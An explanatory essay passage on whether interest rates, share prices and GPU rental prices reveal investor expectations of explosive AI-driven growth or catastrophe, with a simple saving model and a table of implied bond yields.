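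Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2023) made the most careful argument from markets. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and good reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. So if investors expected explosive growth or extinction, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. In the standard model of saving,

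*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. Investors who were certain of twenty ordinary years followed by ten explosive ones would demand an average of 9% a year on a thirty-year bond. Real yields in 2026 are nowhere near that.

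This is strong evidence that investors as a whole don't confidently expect an explosion. But the same model implies much smaller rises if they merely consider one possible:

| Chance of ten explosive years | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

The yield rises so little because savings are worth most to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures have the most influence on the price. Nobody could pick out a rise of 0.3 points among the other things that move interest rates. Economist Writing Every Day's *Bubble Worries Mean Diversify…. But How?* points to two of these, central banks and the cost of war. Bond prices are therefore good evidence against the claim that everyone in finance can see the singularity coming, but weak evidence against giving it a 10% chance.

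Investors may also be wrong. Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear a catastrophe to bet on it, since its approach should move prices before it happens. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* answers that such bets are hard to place. Insurers can't put a probability on the danger, and several large ones have asked regulators to let them exclude it from their policies. A bet on higher interest rates could pay out before a catastrophe, but a trader who is right about AI and five years too early can still go bankrupt. These obstacles explain how a mistaken price might last, but they give no reason to think the current price is mistaken.

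Share prices are even harder to interpret. Railways and the internet both changed the economy, yet according to EconoFact, investment in each collapsed after a boom and share prices fell sharply. A crash in AI shares would therefore not rule out an economic transformation, and today's high prices could reflect an ordinary technology that makes a few companies very profitable.

Todd's measure, the price of computing, is a more direct test. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour when he wrote, and he estimated that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could do the job of an office worker paid $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 worth of work an hour, and companies would bid up the rent until much of the gap between the two had closed. Rents usually fall by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. A shortage of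 chips could cause a rise of that size even if AI were only a popular tool. A tenfold or hundredfold rise that lasted for years would be very hard to explain unless AI were replacing people on a large scale.
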